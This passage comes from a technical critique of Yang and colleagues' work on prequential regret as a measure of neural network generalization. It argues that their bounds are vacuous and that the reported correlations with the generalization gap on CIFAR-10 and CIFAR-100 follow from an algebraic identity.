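kl(a ‖ p) = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln[(m + n)/m] ≤ ln[(m + n)/m],

because a is at most p. On the other side, C(m + n, m) is the product of the m fractions (m + n)/m, (m + n − 1)/(m − 1), and so on down to (n + 1)/1. Each is at least (m + n)/m, so

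(1/m) ln C(m + n, m) ≥ ln[(m + n)/m].

The bound therefore allows a test error of 100% for every m, n and training error, even if the regret is zero. With 15,000 training and 10,000 test images, the term for the split alone allows a divergence of up to 1.12 nats, and a test error of 100% requires a divergence of at most 0.51 nats.

The bound for deterministic training fails in the same way. It rules out a given number of test errors only if the probability that a random split would put that many of the errors in the test set is below a threshold, and this threshold is less than 1/C(m + n, m). If all test answers are wrong and all training answers are right, the probability is exactly 1/C(m + n, m), and it is larger if there are training errors too. The bound therefore never rules out a test error of 100%, because a description that can identify the split can also specify a predictor that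 is right on the training examples and wrong on the test examples.

To get from an average regret to a statement about one run, the proof multiplies the regret by 2/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. At 95% confidence, this factor is 40. Even without the penalty for the split, the bound could then exclude a test error of 100% with the same numbers of images only if the regret were below 0.018 bits per image. Yang and colleagues report how well the regret correlates with generalization, but not the values of the bounds.

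### Why the regret tracks the generalization gap

Separately from the bounds, Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random 15,000 of the 50,000 training images. They trained 20 networks for each of 27 combinations of depth, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They computed the regret with 40 growing blocks and compared it with the generalization gap, both in loss and in error rate. They kept only networks with a training accuracy above 85%, following an earlier study by Kawaguchi and colleagues, which also supplied the figures for the rival measures.

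| Measure | Pearson correlation, loss gap | Pearson correlation, error gap | Rank correlation, loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret per image | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Information in the weights about the training set | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Combined information in weights and activations | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize the contrast between 0.92 and the weight measure's 0.25, since that is the only other measure that concerns the model alone. They attribute its poor result to the difficulty of estimating it, which involves fitting a Gaussian distribution over all the weights. The lead over the combined measure is much smaller.

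A high correlation is what one should expect, whatever the weights contain. Dividing the earlier identity by the number of training images gives

regret per image = generalization gap in loss + EDL per image.

The left side is the predictor in the experiment and the first term on the right is its target. They differ only by the EDL per image. If the EDL per image varied independently of the gap, a correlation of 0.92 would mean that its standard deviation across networks was about 43% of the gap's.

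When the training loss is close to zero, the regret is nearly the cumulative loss, a sum of losses on images the network had not yet seen, and the gap is nearly the test loss, an average over other unseen images. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the last block, about 12% of the images, is itself an ordinary test set. The identity holds for any learner that gives probabilities, including one with no weights, such as a forecaster that copies the labels of the most similar stored images. A correlation between regret and gap is therefore no evidence that the regret measures a description of the weights.

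Yang and colleagues are right that the regret needs no data beyond the training set. Neither does holding out part of that set, which takes one or two training runs instead of 40 successive rounds. They do not compare the regret with this simpler estimate. Comparing the two would show whether the losses on the early blocks add any information to the loss on the last one.

Yang and colleagues also trained 99 networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 images, with three runs for each of 33 settings, and the Pearson correlations were again at least 0.9. Three networks had negative regret, which cannot be a description length. They were small, with very strong weight decay and training accuracy below 25%, so their final training loss was higher than their average loss while forecasting. Yang and colleagues set these cases aside because the theorem requires networks to fit their training data, and these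 were far from doing so.
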